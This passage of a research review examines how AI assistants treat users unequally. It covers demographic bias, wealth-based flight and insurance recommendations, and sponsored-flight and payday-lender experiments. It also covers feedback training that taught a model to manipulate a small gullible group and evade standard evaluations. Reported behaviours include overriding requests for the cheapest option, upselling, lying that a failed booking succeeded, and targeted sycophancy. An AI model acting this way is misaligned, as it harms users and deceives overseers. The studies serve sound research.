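The researchers also tested single facts. They added an income (above $200,000 a year, below $15,000, or in between), an education level (a degree or dropping out of high school) or a disability to ten profiles, and found no significant effect in any of three models. This is some evidence that models don't give users worse answers simply for being poor. But with only ten profiles, the test could easily have missed a gap of two or three points, about the size of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Two of the three models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and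 GPT-OSS 20B, had not favoured advantaged users in the main experiment either.

Gender and religion affected some models' answers, though not always in the same direction. When asked to recommend how someone should handle a difficult emotion, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose worse advice for women than for men. Letting it reason before answering reduced that gap by about two thirds.

### Why the studies disagree

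The table compares the largest gaps between groups of users in these studies.

| Study | What the model saw | What the researchers measured | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | A biography | Correct answers | 25 points between an educated and a less educated Iranian (Claude 3 Opus) |
| Zhang and colleagues | A one-line statement | Correct answers on TruthfulQA | 3.8 points (Llama 3.3) |
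| Eloundou and colleagues | A name | Quality, as graded by GPT-4o | None detected |
| Neplenbroek and colleagues | A real conversation | Advice | $883 in salary, or two answers in 50 |
| Fang and colleagues | A detailed profile | Emotional understanding | About 7 points, in favour of disadvantaged users (Qwen2.5 7B) |

Much of the variation comes from how the model gets information about the user. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) signalled the same groups through names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels, and the conclusions about bias changed with the method. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) cites research in which dialect and explicit labels had stronger effects than names or earlier conversations. That fits the table, where the largest effects come from biographies and detailed profiles.

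The results also depend on which people are studied. Poole-Dayan and colleagues invented extreme cases, while Neplenbroek and colleagues averaged over thousands of real conversations, which rarely mentioned the person's demographic traits. Both results could be right about the same assistant if most people in a group see almost no difference while the few who resemble Alexei get much worse answers. An average for the whole group would hide this.

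The effect also varies widely between models. The same biographies lowered Claude 3 Opus's score by 26 points and GPT-4's by less than one. A result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even one from the same year.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. Knowledge questions have fixed answers, so a model has less room to vary than when it suggests a salary. In one striking example from an experiment described by TNW (2025), a model advised a woman to ask for $280,000 and a man with the same details to ask for $400,000. The gaps were largest in law and medicine, while men and women received almost identical advice in the social sciences. FlowingData's *salary negotiation bias from chatbots* (2025) reports that the researchers tested five models and found much more bias in their salary figures than in their scores on knowledge tests.

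Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) reports that a newer Harvard and MIT study of 86,000 AI responses also found that the same candidate gets very different salary advice depending on gender. The number of responses makes a chance result unlikely but doesn't show how large the gap is. Llama 3's higher recommendations for women in the study by Kearney and colleagues don't necessarily contradict these findings, because in that study the model usually had to infer gender from a conversation. When a prompt states the candidate's gender, a model may treat it as information about what employers pay, and so repeat an existing pay gap as advice.

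Multiple-choice tests also can't measure the quality of a model's writing. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that the quality of the English in a request affects the quality of the English in the reply. Someone who asks in faulty English for help with an email may get back a draft with mistakes, and may not know English well enough to spot them.

Based on these studies, a strong and explicit cue probably lowers the quality of some models' answers. For ordinary users, the average differences between groups are probably small. But the evidence for this comes mainly from open models and from OpenAI's own tests of models it released in 2024 or earlier, so it is weaker for the assistants most people use now.

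### When the user asks about someone else

Some studies that seem to be about unequal service to users test third-person fairness, which is how a model treats the people described in a prompt. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) told six models to act as a school counsellor and choose recommendations for a student. They changed only the words that identified the student, such as "low-income" or "affluent", and collected 243,000 responses. A biased recommendation would harm the student, whoever is using the assistant.

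The clearest differences were by social class. When given no other information about a student, the models rated a low-income student's prospects after graduation 0.59 points lower than those of "a student" on a scale from 1 to 4, and an affluent student's 0.39 points higher. Not every result matched human prejudice. For example, the models recommended more ambitious college plans for Black girls than for "a student".

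Details about the student made the bias much smaller. The average difference from "a student" was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete ones, such as grades and attendance. For social class, it fell from 0.31 points when the models were given only the label to 0.08 when they were also given average grades and attendance. Models seem to rely on stereotypes most when they have little other information. If the same holds for advice to users, new users would be at greater risk than people whose assistants have a lot of information about them, although Fang and colleagues found that background information can also do harm.

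These models were more recent than those in most of the studies of users, and their bias varied widely. GPT-5.2 was the least biased, with a significant overall difference for only one of the 14 groups, working-class students. Grok 4.1 Fast had the largest gap between rich and poor students. DeepSeek Reasoner was as biased with concrete information as without it.

*Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) comes closer to studying first-person fairness, because it examines mathematics and science explanations written for a particular student. All four models tested gave more complex explanations to high-income students, in both Indian and American settings, while race, gender and caste mostly made no significant difference. A simpler explanation isn't necessarily worse, but family income is an unreliable guide to how much mathematics someone knows, so a capable student from a poor family could get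 an explanation below their level.

### Removing irrelevant facts before answering

An assistant could avoid some of these differences by ignoring facts about the user that don't matter to the question. Zhang and colleagues propose a way to do this without retraining the model, which they call identity-robust generation. It has three steps:

1. Software finds any explicit statement of identity in the request, and a language model judges whether removing it would change the information needed for the answer.
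2. A model rewrites the request without the irrelevant statements, and the assistant answers the new version.
3. If the product adapts its style to the user, a model may then change the presentation, such as the reading level. A final check compares the two versions and keeps the neutral one if the meaning has changed.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user mentions being in high school and then asks about the sign of the covenant for Jewish males. The method removes the high school detail but keeps "Jewish", because the question depends on it. Removing only details that the question doesn't depend on comes close to the standard of equal quality.

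The user's stated identity seemed to affect the answers given more than whether the models had the right answer available. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using Llama 3.3's internal activity. The classifier's accuracy stayed between 86% and 87% whichever identity the user stated, while the accuracy of the model's own answers varied by up to 3.8 points.

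To measure the method's effect, the researchers averaged how far each identity's score was from the mean for all 18 identities. Across three models and four tests, the first two steps reduced this variation by 77% on average. Llama 3.3's variation on TruthfulQA fell from 0.89 to 0.15 points. Its accuracy was 80.5%, compared with 80.3% when the user stated no identity, so the variation didn't shrink because everyone's answers got worse. The researchers also checked 500 rewritten questions by hand and agreed with 98.8% of them. The mistakes included removing "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair.

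Most of the gaps were already small, so a 77% reduction often amounts to less than one percentage point. The main exception was gpt-oss-20B on a hard test of general knowledge, where the variation fell from 4.48 points to 0.25. Telling the models to ignore the user's identity was much less reliable. It reduced the variation on TruthfulQA by only 11%, and increased it by 32% on a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that a similar instruction worked only for political questions.

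Training can also narrow the gap between groups. Fang and colleagues trained two small models on about 500 pairs of answers, in which the preferred answer was correct and ignored the user's irrelevant profile. The gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users fell from 1.7 points to 0.4 in one model. In the other, a 5.5-point gap favouring advantaged users became a 2.3-point gap favouring disadvantaged users. Both models became slightly worse at following instructions.

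Identity-robust generation handles only facts that the user states outright. It would remove "I come from a small village" from Alexei's request, but the researchers didn't design it to correct his English or to remove an earlier conversation about budgets from the assistant's memory. A company could extend it to delete a user's plan and account age from the background text the model receives, but a router could still use those facts to choose a smaller model.

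## Whether assistants steer wealthier users towards dearer options

In tests, a user's apparent wealth affects assistants' recommendations more consistently than it affects the accuracy of their answers. When they can see a user's finances, most of the models tested choose more expensive flights and insurance plans for a rich user than for a poor one who makes the same request. Many rich users might welcome this, but in some of the tests the user had asked for the cheapest option, and in others the company running the assistant stood to earn money from the expensive one.

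### Thirty-two people called Alex

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as personal assistants that shop for their users. The assistant searched one of three fixed lists of 200 options and recommended five. The lists covered flights from Denver to Chicago ($91 to $883), health insurance plans in Colorado ($85 to $1,350 a month), and doctoral programmes in computer science, which ranged from costing the student $61,000 a year to paying them $20,000. Prices were the same for everyone, so an assistant could change what a user would pay only by recommending different options.

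The researchers wrote 32 profiles of an imaginary user called Alex. The profiles cover every combination of five traits with two values each: finances (wealthy or struggling), job (senior or entry-level), health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each of the 16 wealthy profiles therefore matches a low-income one in everything but finances. They tested every profile with the same 20 requests. Some were neutral ("Find me a flight"), while others asked for the cheapest option, the best one, or one below a price limit.

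The discrimination gap is the difference between the average prices recommended to the two groups:

Δ = E[p | wealthy] − E[p | low-income]

Here p is the average price of the five recommended options. If the wealthy profiles get flights averaging $300 and the low-income ones get flights averaging $200, the gap is $100. A positive gap shows that wealth affected the recommendations, but not that it made anybody worse off.

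In the main version of the experiment, the assistant could look up any of the five traits with a software tool, and could also choose not to. These are the gaps, averaged over all the requests:

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $141 | $158 | $2,322 |
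| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5 mini | $74 | $124 | $2,647 |
| GPT-5 nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | Unreliable |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $145 | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $112 | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Qwen3.5 35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | $138 | $195 | $2,872 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |

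Eight of the 13 models recommended significantly more expensive options to wealthy profiles in every domain with reliable results. The unreliable results came from Gemini models that invented options or prices in more than half of their trials. More capable models did not treat users more equally, and within the GPT-5 family, the gap for flights grew with model size.

The two models with the smallest gaps for flights seem to have had small gaps for different reasons. Qwen3.5 2B looked up the user's finances in only 30% of trials, so it often lacked the information to act on. GPT-5 nano looked them up in 87% of trials but made little use of them when choosing flights. However, its gap for flights rose to $64 when the researchers put the user's whole profile into its instructions.

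### Wealth in the inbox

In another version of the experiment, Priyanshu and colleagues replaced the profile tool with an inbox of ten emails, two for each trait. The subject lines were the same for both groups and only the contents differed. The email titled "Your Annual Tax Filing" listed $847,000 in capital gains for the wealthy Alex and $31,400 in wages for the low-income Alex.

None of the 13 models showed a significant gap when they could see only the emails' subject lines. When they could open all ten emails, the average gap for flights was about a third of the gap with the profile tool.

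The gap often grew when an assistant could read fewer emails. With a limit of two emails instead of full access, the gap for flights rose from $59 to $248 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from $91 to $175 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini opened both of the emails about money first in 97% of trials with this limit, so in those trials it chose flights knowing only about Alex's finances. A privacy setting that limits how many emails an assistant reads won't help much if the assistant can choose the most revealing ones.

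These inboxes revealed more about users' finances than a real inbox would, since a fifth of the messages were about finances, while real inboxes are mostly newsletters and delivery notices. But an assistant with a long memory could collect such clues over several months, and the study did not test that.

### Hiding part of the profile

The researchers also blocked one trait at a time in the profile tool. When they blocked finances, the gap for flights fell to between −$11 and $17 in all 13 models. When they blocked any other trait, most of the gap remained.

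Hiding the user's job increased the gap for flights in 12 of the 13 models, and did the same for insurance. The largest proportional rise for insurance was GPT-5.5's, from $122 to $171 a month, or 40%. (One passage in the paper gives the higher figure as $151, but the full results table has $171, which matches the 40% rise.) The gap probably grew because half of the wealthy profiles have entry-level jobs, which make those users look less rich unless the job is hidden.

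Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that hiding sensitive facts is not enough, because assistants can infer a user's wealth from what remains. That is very plausible, but hiding traits in these profiles could not have shown it. The wealthy Alexes are exactly as likely as the low-income ones to be executives or to live in an expensive neighbourhood. With finances hidden, nothing else in the profile separates the two groups, so the gap between them had to fall to about zero. Among real people, job and neighbourhood are correlated with wealth, and an assistant could use them to guess it. The email experiment is better evidence that assistants can infer wealth, because they had to infer it from the text of messages.

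### What the user wants and what the user can afford

What these assistants did can reasonably be defended. The more expensive options were usually better, with direct flights, better cabins, lower insurance deductibles (the amount a patient pays before the insurer does) and higher-ranked universities. People with more money buy more of these things. If a wealthy Alex just asks for "a flight", a direct one for $350 may be a better answer than the $91 one, and the low-income Alex may prefer not to be told about it. The researchers accept that, for neutral requests, they can't say whether users were worse off.

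Wealth shows how much someone could pay but not how much they want to, and some millionaires always fly economy. Past purchases are better evidence of a person's taste, and an assistant with access to their inbox may have that evidence too. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) gave models acting as travel assistants a user's past choices, a description of the user, or both. This information could greatly raise or lower the amount a model was in effect willing to pay, which also varied between models.

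Poorer users can also lose from this kind of guess. Suppose an assistant recommends an insurance plan to a low-income Alex that costs $100 a month less than another but has a deductible $4,000 higher. Alex saves $1,200 in a healthy year but ends up $2,800 worse off in a year with a serious illness, and half of these profiles have a chronic condition. An assistant that assumes poor people want the lowest monthly price could make an expensive mistake for them, but it would appear in the discrimination gap only as a lower price.

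Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the assistants were upselling, because most of the shift in recommendations was among wealthy users. Compared with users about whom the assistant knew nothing, wealthy users got flights that cost $85 more and low-income users got flights that cost $51 less. For insurance, the figures were $172 more and $14 less. When requests for a flight or a plan were neutral, wealthy users got options that were 36 percentile points higher on the price list on average, while the options for low-income users hardly changed. But this pattern would also appear if the assistants recommended fairly cheap options by default, because they would then have little room to go lower. For doctoral programmes, the larger shift was downwards, among low-income users.

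The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls these assistants "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", in which sellers use personal data to decide what each customer pays. In this experiment, the buyer's own assistant, not a seller, picked the more expensive flight, using information that the buyer had shared to get help. The researchers regard this use of the information as a breach of contextual integrity, whether or not the buyer likes the flight.

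### Asking for the cheapest flight

An assistant might recommend more expensive flights to wealthier users because it infers that they would prefer them, or because they can afford them. Both explanations predict the same result for neutral requests, but a request for the cheapest flight can distinguish them. If the assistant is inferring preferences, the gap between wealthier and other users should disappear when they ask for the cheapest flight. If it is responding to what users can afford, the gap may well remain, because the request doesn't change their wealth.

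Priyanshu and colleagues give the results for three models:

| Model | Gap for flights, all requests | Gap when the user asks for the cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $20 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $208 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users who had asked for the cheapest, and $128 to low-income users who had asked for the same thing. The cheapest flight on the list cost $91, but each figure is an average of five recommendations, so even a perfect assistant would have averaged more than $91. The low-income users' results show that five flights averaging $128 were available, so the wealthy users' recommendations were on average $208 more expensive than necessary.

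A single unusual choice among the five flights couldn't have produced a gap that large. Replacing the cheapest flight on the list with the most expensive one adds $792, which raises the average of the five by only $158, so typically at least two of the five must have been more expensive. The $20 gaps for the other two models are much easier to explain innocently. They could arise if the assistant listed four cheap flights for everyone and then added a fifth, as an alternative, that cost $100 more for wealthy users.

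In one case the researchers describe, a user asked for the most affordable flight to Chicago. With no personal data, the assistant recommended the $91 ticket. With access to the user's email, it read three messages about money and recommended a $601 business-class seat. The researchers guess that the model takes "cheapest" to mean the cheapest option this person would be comfortable with. The models seldom mentioned that they had considered anything besides cost, or that a cheaper flight existed.

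This is strong evidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash steers users by ability to pay. For Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5, it is mostly evidence against such steering, because around 90% of Claude's gap and 80% of GPT-5's disappeared when users said what they wanted. Claude had the largest gap for flights overall, but it mostly followed the preferences users stated. The paper's conclusion that assistants override users' preferences "in most cases" is stronger than these three results support.

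The study has other limits. The profiles, emails and lists were all invented, and each test was a single request. Alex was always either rich or struggling, which probably makes the effect larger than ordinary income differences would. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product. This is a fair objection because the test was run through an API, and an audit of the shopping product could address it. The 13 models did not include any of the GPT-6 models that ChatGPT users received in October 2026.

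### When the company earns a commission

Nobody profited from the more expensive flights in that experiment, but *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave the company an interest in the outcome. It put 23 models in the role of an assistant on a flight-booking website, with a system prompt asking them to favour three sponsoring airlines. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the assistant had to recommend one of two economy flights. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other cost $500 to $699. The researchers picked the sponsors at random for each trial.

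Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, they recommended it to 64.1% of high-SES customers, such as a neurosurgeon or a senior attorney, and to 48.6% of low-SES customers, such as a warehouse worker. The difference was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 but only 2 for Claude Opus 4.5. Three weaker models recommended the sponsored flight slightly more often to low-SES customers.

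Wu and colleagues give three sets of figures for how often Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsored flight. The introduction gives 74% for high-SES customers and 27% for low-SES ones, without naming a condition. The results section gives 0% for low-SES customers, averaged over reasoning settings. An appendix gives 65% for high-SES customers and 8% for low-SES ones with reasoning switched on. The appendix figures are probably right, because only they fit the 57-point difference and the 37% overall average reported elsewhere in the paper.

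Reasoning before answering raised the rate at which models recommended the sponsored flight to high-SES customers by 17.5 percentage points. It lowered the rate for low-SES customers by 9 points, although this change was not statistically significant across all the models. Models may use some of the extra reasoning to work out what the customer can afford. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception, as it never recommended the sponsored flight to high-SES customers when it reasoned first.

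The travel writer Gary Leff defends the models in View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*. He points out that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, that a richer traveller might well pay more for Emirates than for British Airways, and that the models were following instructions. The instructions explain why the models recommended so many sponsored flights, but not why they recommended more of them to neurosurgeons, since wealth wasn't part of the instructions. A taste for better airlines could explain part of the difference. But the sponsors were random, so the better airline would be the sponsored one only about half the time, and an assistant that chose purely by airline would recommend the sponsored flight to about 50% of rich customers, compared with the 64% observed.

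The two groups also differed in circumstances other than wealth. The high-SES customers were flying to a concert, on holiday or to visit friends, while the low-SES customers were dealing with a problem at their apartment or a relative who needed care. An assistant might offer a cheaper flight to somebody in a family emergency regardless of their income. The researchers' follow-up experiment is better evidence about wealth itself because it varied how much money the customer had.

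### Modelling the trade-off

In the follow-up, the assistant also learned how much money the customer had, from $400 to $200,000, and what commission the company would earn (1%, 10% or 20%). Wu and colleagues then fitted a formula to each model's choices. They assume that a flight is worth V − c/w to the customer, where V is the value of the trip, c is the price and w is the customer's wealth. Paying $600 therefore hurts a poor customer more than a rich one. The company earns a basic profit plus a commission of r × c. If V and the basic profit are the same for both flights, they cancel out, and the chance of recommending the sponsored one is

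P = σ(α + β × (c₀ − c₁)/w + γ × r × c₁)

where c₀ is the price of the ordinary flight, c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers estimated α, the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, along with β and γ, the weights it puts on the customer's interests and the company's.

Suppose the sponsored flight costs $1,350 and the other costs $600. For a customer with $1,000, (c₀ − c₁)/w is −0.75, so a positive β makes the sponsored flight much less likely. For a customer with $200,000, it is about −0.004, so β makes almost no difference. After the researchers put β and γ on comparable scales, Gemini 3 Pro had a β of 2.57 and a γ of 0.01, meaning it responded strongly to the customer's wealth and barely at all to the commission.

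β measures how far an assistant's treatment of customers depends on their wealth. Wu and colleagues interpret a high β as concern for the customer. It did protect poor customers, but it is also why rich ones got the expensive flight. A completely loyal assistant and a completely disloyal one can also get the same β. An assistant that recommended the cheap flight to everybody would have a β of zero, as Claude Opus 4.5 did, and Grok 4.1 Fast, which recommended the sponsored flight almost every time with reasoning on, had a β close to zero too.

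Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated this experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo. At a 1% commission, the model recommended the sponsored flight in 15% of trials when the customer had $500 and in 93% when the customer had $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% never changed the rate by more than 5 points. (They also report that their α of 0.81 closely matches the original 0.86, but theirs is on a log-odds scale, where 0.81 corresponds to 69%, while the original seems to be a probability already.)

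The weak effect of commission is the closest evidence these experiments offer on customer value. If a model favoured customers who were worth more to the company, its behaviour should have changed depending on whether the company earned $13 or $270 from a ticket, but mostly it didn't. However, a commission on one sale is not customer lifetime value, and none of these studies gave a model a value score or a churn score.

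### Where poorer users fare worse

In a second experiment, the customer asked to book the cheaper flight by name, and Wu and colleagues recorded how often the assistant mentioned the sponsored alternative anyway. With reasoning on, Gemini 3 Pro mentioned it to 93% of high-SES customers and 66% of low-SES ones. Two open-weight models mentioned it more often to low-SES customers. Llama 4 Maverick did so with 31% of high-SES customers and 53% of low-SES ones, and Qwen3 Next with 31% and 55%.

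The paper describes this as a trend among open-source models, but it varies by model and setting. Without reasoning, Qwen3 Next brought up the sponsored flight almost every time for both groups. Llama 3.1 70B, also open-weight, brought it up more often to high-SES customers with or without reasoning. Still, if a company chose Llama 4 Maverick for its booking website, low-SES customers would have to turn down more unwanted offers of flights costing about twice as much than high-SES customers would.

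Some sponsored products are aimed at people without money. In a third experiment, a user who couldn't cover rent or needed to buy insulin for a younger brother asked what to do. The system prompt told the assistant to promote two payday lenders, which make small loans at very high cost, if it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended the lenders, but the other nine models tested did so at least 60% of the time. The experiment had no wealthy comparison group, so it doesn't show that the models treat poor people differently. But an assistant that doesn't recommend the expensive flight to poorer customers could still send them to an expensive lender.

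### The thirty-token prompt and other remedies

A user can do quite a lot about sponsored recommendations with one extra sentence. Maier and colleagues repeated the Mumbai experiment on ten open-weight models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. All ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight more often to high-SES customers, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of them. The researchers then added one of four instructions to the customer's message, none longer than thirty tokens. These are the average rates at which the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight:

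| What the customer adds | Sponsored flight recommended |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

With the last instruction, the two OpenAI models never recommended the sponsored flight in 200 trials. The result also depends little on which model grades the replies. Three models graded the same replies, and their rates for the instructions were within 5 points of one another, although their rates without any instruction ranged from 47% to 71%.

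Despite the paper's title, the table may not account for most of the effect, since asking for the cheapest acceptable flight was almost as effective without one. The remedy therefore suits people who care mainly about price. A traveller who would pay a bit more for a shorter journey needs the table without that request. The researchers didn't test this, so nobody knows how well it works.

It is also unclear whether the instruction would stop an assistant from steering wealthier users towards more expensive options when there is no sponsor. The customers in this experiment had only two flights to choose from, and the assistant could see both. Alex's assistant had to search through 200 flights, ten at a time, so a neutral table of the ones it found could still leave out the cheap ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash was plainly asked for the cheapest flight and still recommended more expensive ones to wealthy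 users.

A price limit worked better in that setting. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap fell to nearly zero for most of the capable models, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still had one. The gap shrank partly because flights between $91 and $200 can't differ by more than $109. A limit also requires the user to know what a reasonable price is, since the assistant can still recommend a $390 flight to someone who sets the limit at $400.

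Companies can change the system prompt instead, with mixed results. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's best interests, many recommended fewer sponsored flights, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended more, often in over 90% of trials. Maier and colleagues found that such an instruction lowered the rate for GPT-4o from 45% to 26%, while the customer's own request for a table lowered it to zero. A company that wants to honour a request for the cheapest flight could do so more reliably with ordinary software that finds the cheapest matching flight and checks that the assistant has recommended it.

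*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* recommends that a person approve a travel assistant's choices instead of giving it full autonomy. That would stop the assistant from buying a $601 ticket unasked, but the person would also need to see the $91 one. *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, proposes making the companies that develop and deploy AI assistants fiduciaries, with a legal duty of loyalty to the user like a trustee's, especially in areas such as finance and health care. This duty would clearly forbid recommending a business-class seat to someone who had asked for the most affordable flight. Its requirements are much less clear when a wealthy Alex just asks for a flight, because no study has yet asked real users which recommendation they would have preferred.

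## Whether product metrics can teach an assistant to treat users differently

In the shopping experiments, researchers put facts about users' finances where the assistant could find them. But an assistant could also learn during training to treat users differently, without anyone asking for this, if the training rewards whatever gets a good reaction. Companies use people's reactions to train assistants and to choose which version to release. In a simulation, a model trained this way learned to recognise a small group of users and give harmful answers only to them. There is no similar evidence that a company has trained an assistant to favour users by their predicted value.

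### Why telling users apart can pay

Suppose a company rewards an assistant whenever a user approves of its answer, and the assistant can be either frank or flattering.

| | Share of users | Approve a frank answer | Approve a flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 95% | 70% | 50% |
| Everyone else | 5% | 30% | 90% |

An assistant that flatters only the 5% of users who prefer flattery, and is frank with everyone else, wins approval 71% of the time (0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 90%). One that is always frank wins approval 68% of the time (0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 30%), and one that always flatters, 52%. Training can therefore reward an assistant for telling the two groups apart, although nobody asked for it. A company that compared only constant frankness with constant flattery might think its training encourages frankness.

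Flattery can raise approval even if the assistant is poor at identifying the 5%. If a user has probability q of belonging to that group, a frank answer gets approval with probability 0.7 − 0.4q and a flattering one with probability 0.5 + 0.4q, so flattery does better when q is above 25%. Suppose 80% of the group and 10% of everyone else mention being lonely. Flattering everyone who mentions it raises overall approval to 68.5%, even though 70% of the people flattered would have preferred a frank answer.

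The group's small size doesn't protect it either. If it made up 2% of users instead of 5%, flattering its members would raise the overall score by 1.2 points instead of 3, but the assistant would still gain as much in each conversation with one of them.

Customer value plays no part in this example. The 5% are the people who most readily give approval when flattered, and their value to the company could be high or low.

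### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would produce a strategy like this. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in most of their tests. Other language models simulated the users and their reactions. In each round, the assistant talked to many users, and the researchers trained it towards replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down. They repeated this with each new version until approval stopped rising.

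At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, and the assistant learned to behave badly within a few rounds. It encouraged people who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a booking tool failed, it told the user that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. When people asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks. It also agreed with extreme political opinions.

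The researchers then made the therapy-like conversations more realistic by having most users disapprove of harmful encouragement. Each conversation began with background hinting either that the user was gullible and dependent on the chatbot or that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This also happened when the background didn't reveal that the vulnerable users were gullible, so some cue that distinguishes these users seems to be enough.

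Standard evaluations missed this behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran two tests for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear, and one for toxic language. The trained models often scored about the same as the original, and with 2% vulnerable users the difference disappeared entirely, probably because the test questions lacked the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. A counterfactual test could find it, but only if the tester happened to vary the right fact about the user. A company could also have another model read the assistant's conversations from training, which outsiders don't have. This method caught the blatant cases but not always the subtle ones.

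The two attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results:

- **Adding safety examples.** These made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs. They did little to reduce the harm in the therapy-like conversations, but they improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so it looked safer than it was.
- **Filtering the training data.** GPT-4o mini removed conversations in which the assistant had behaved harmfully. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of them instead. In some other settings it became harmful even though the filter had let through only borderline examples.

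The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a company that checked the reasoning for bad intentions might not have found any.

The experiment was a simulation with a small model, in settings chosen because bad behaviour would win approval there. Williams and colleagues admit that the feedback in one of the settings was unrealistic. They found similar problems in Google's Gemma 2 models, but the largest had only 27 billion parameters. The experiment shows that training can produce targeted harm, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real products.

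Later work hasn't settled this. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), researchers trained models on the reactions of simulated audiences and again found that this could make the models misbehave. The researchers note that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims, which might reduce the effect. Two Meta studies used larger models and real people's feedback, but neither looked for targeting.

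### Training on real reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to earn heart emojis from people using the Meta AI chatbot. They chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to keep using the product. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. That would be the difference between, for example, 20% and about 21% of users staying. People who already like a chatbot are likely both to give hearts and to keep using it, so the hearts may not have caused them to stay.

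The researchers trained a second model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, and used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained hardest on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It was more cheerful and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. It also said "bye" four times as often, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a chat. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

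Users gave hearts to about one reply in 1,000, so a 28% increase means going from about 1,000 hearts per million replies to 1,280. A few enthusiastic users were therefore shaping the assistant for everyone, including people who just wanted a correct answer. The model that predicted hearts seemed poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. Its input also included up to ten turns of the conversation, so it could in principle have rewarded flattery for some kinds of user and not others. Han and colleagues broke down the results by what people used the chatbot for, but not by who they were.

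The other Meta study found that some users were getting worse service. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The characters sometimes replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi. The model that scored replies during training was biased towards English, even in these conversations. The team collected examples and corrected the scoring, and the failure rate on a deliberately difficult test fell from 75% to 1.5%. The gap was by language rather than customer value, but it shows that a training score can be biased against one group of users and that a company can fix this by looking at that group separately.

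Meta chose between versions of these characters using week-long A/B tests, in which each version went to a random group of users. It measured how many days people used the characters and how much they used them, leaving out those who hadn't used them. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on the previous one.

The second of these measures can favour heavy users even though it doesn't involve money. Suppose nine people chat for 10 minutes a week and one chats for 200, an average of 29 minutes. A new version makes the heavy user chat 20% more and everyone else 30% less. The average rises to 30.3 minutes, although nine out of ten people are using the product less. If the light users left, the average would rise to 240 minutes. The count of active days would show that they had gone, so there is good reason to use both measures.

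### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

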